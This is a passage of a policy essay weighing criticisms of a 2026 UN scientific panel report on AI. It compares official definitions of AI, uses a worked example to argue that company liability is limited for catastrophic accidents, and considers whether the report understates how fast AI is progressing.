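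They also say that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. This is partly right, since Google supplied the panel's figure for AI-written code, but the time-horizon trend comes from METR, which isn't a developer. There often isn't a better source, so the practical remedy is for the panel to state its confidence in each claim, as Tucker and colleagues propose.

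A different objection concerns the definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four official definitions and finds that people gradually disappear from them:

| Definition | Where a system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
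| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems "vary" in autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems have "varying degrees of autonomy" |

Salvaggio argues that a definition in which machines "perceive, learn and act" makes it easier to overlook who built them, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. The comparison is accurate, but there was a reason to drop "human-defined". A system can learn an objective that no person chose, so requiring human-defined objectives might exclude the systems regulators worry about. The panel could have addressed both concerns by adding that people design, train and deploy these systems.

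The panel acknowledges human responsibility elsewhere. Salvaggio quotes its statement that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions", and Bengio said at the launch that AI "is not some God-given thing" but something people develop under rules they can change. In the September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the panel added that agents' goal-directed behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". These statements answer part of the objection, but they don't change the definition that lawmakers may copy.

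Tucker and colleagues weren't satisfied with the brief either. They argue that companies' liability for misconduct is already a sufficient reason to act, so the panel has no need for contested claims about catastrophe. The panel replies, in effect, with a passage in the brief noting that some losses may be too large for one firm to pay. If an accident has probability p and would cause damage D, but the company has only assets A, then

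expected harm = p × D

expected payment = p × min(D, A)

If an accident has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage and the company has $500 billion in assets, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Liability can work well for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face but works badly for the largest accidents, so the size of the worst plausible accident still matters to the argument.

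### Or does it understate them?

The argument that the report is too mild comes largely from its own co-chairs. Ressa called it the floor of the panel's concern. Bengio described AI systems designing better successors as one plausible scenario and said some people in AI companies think this could be 18 months to two years away. He warned that "we're not ready" but took no position on the date.

When a Reuters reporter asked why the IMF and the World Bank seemed so unconcerned about the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, Bengio answered that economists wait for solid data, and that studies of jobs take a year or two while AI keeps improving. The panel also depends on finished research, so the same delay could lead it to underestimate fast changes. But the delay can also cause the panel to miss good news, such as safeguards that work better than expected, so it doesn't by itself show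 that the danger is greater than the panel says.

The report has turned out to be too cautious about the pace of progress. Ressa said its figures ran only to May. METR's later measurements show faster growth.
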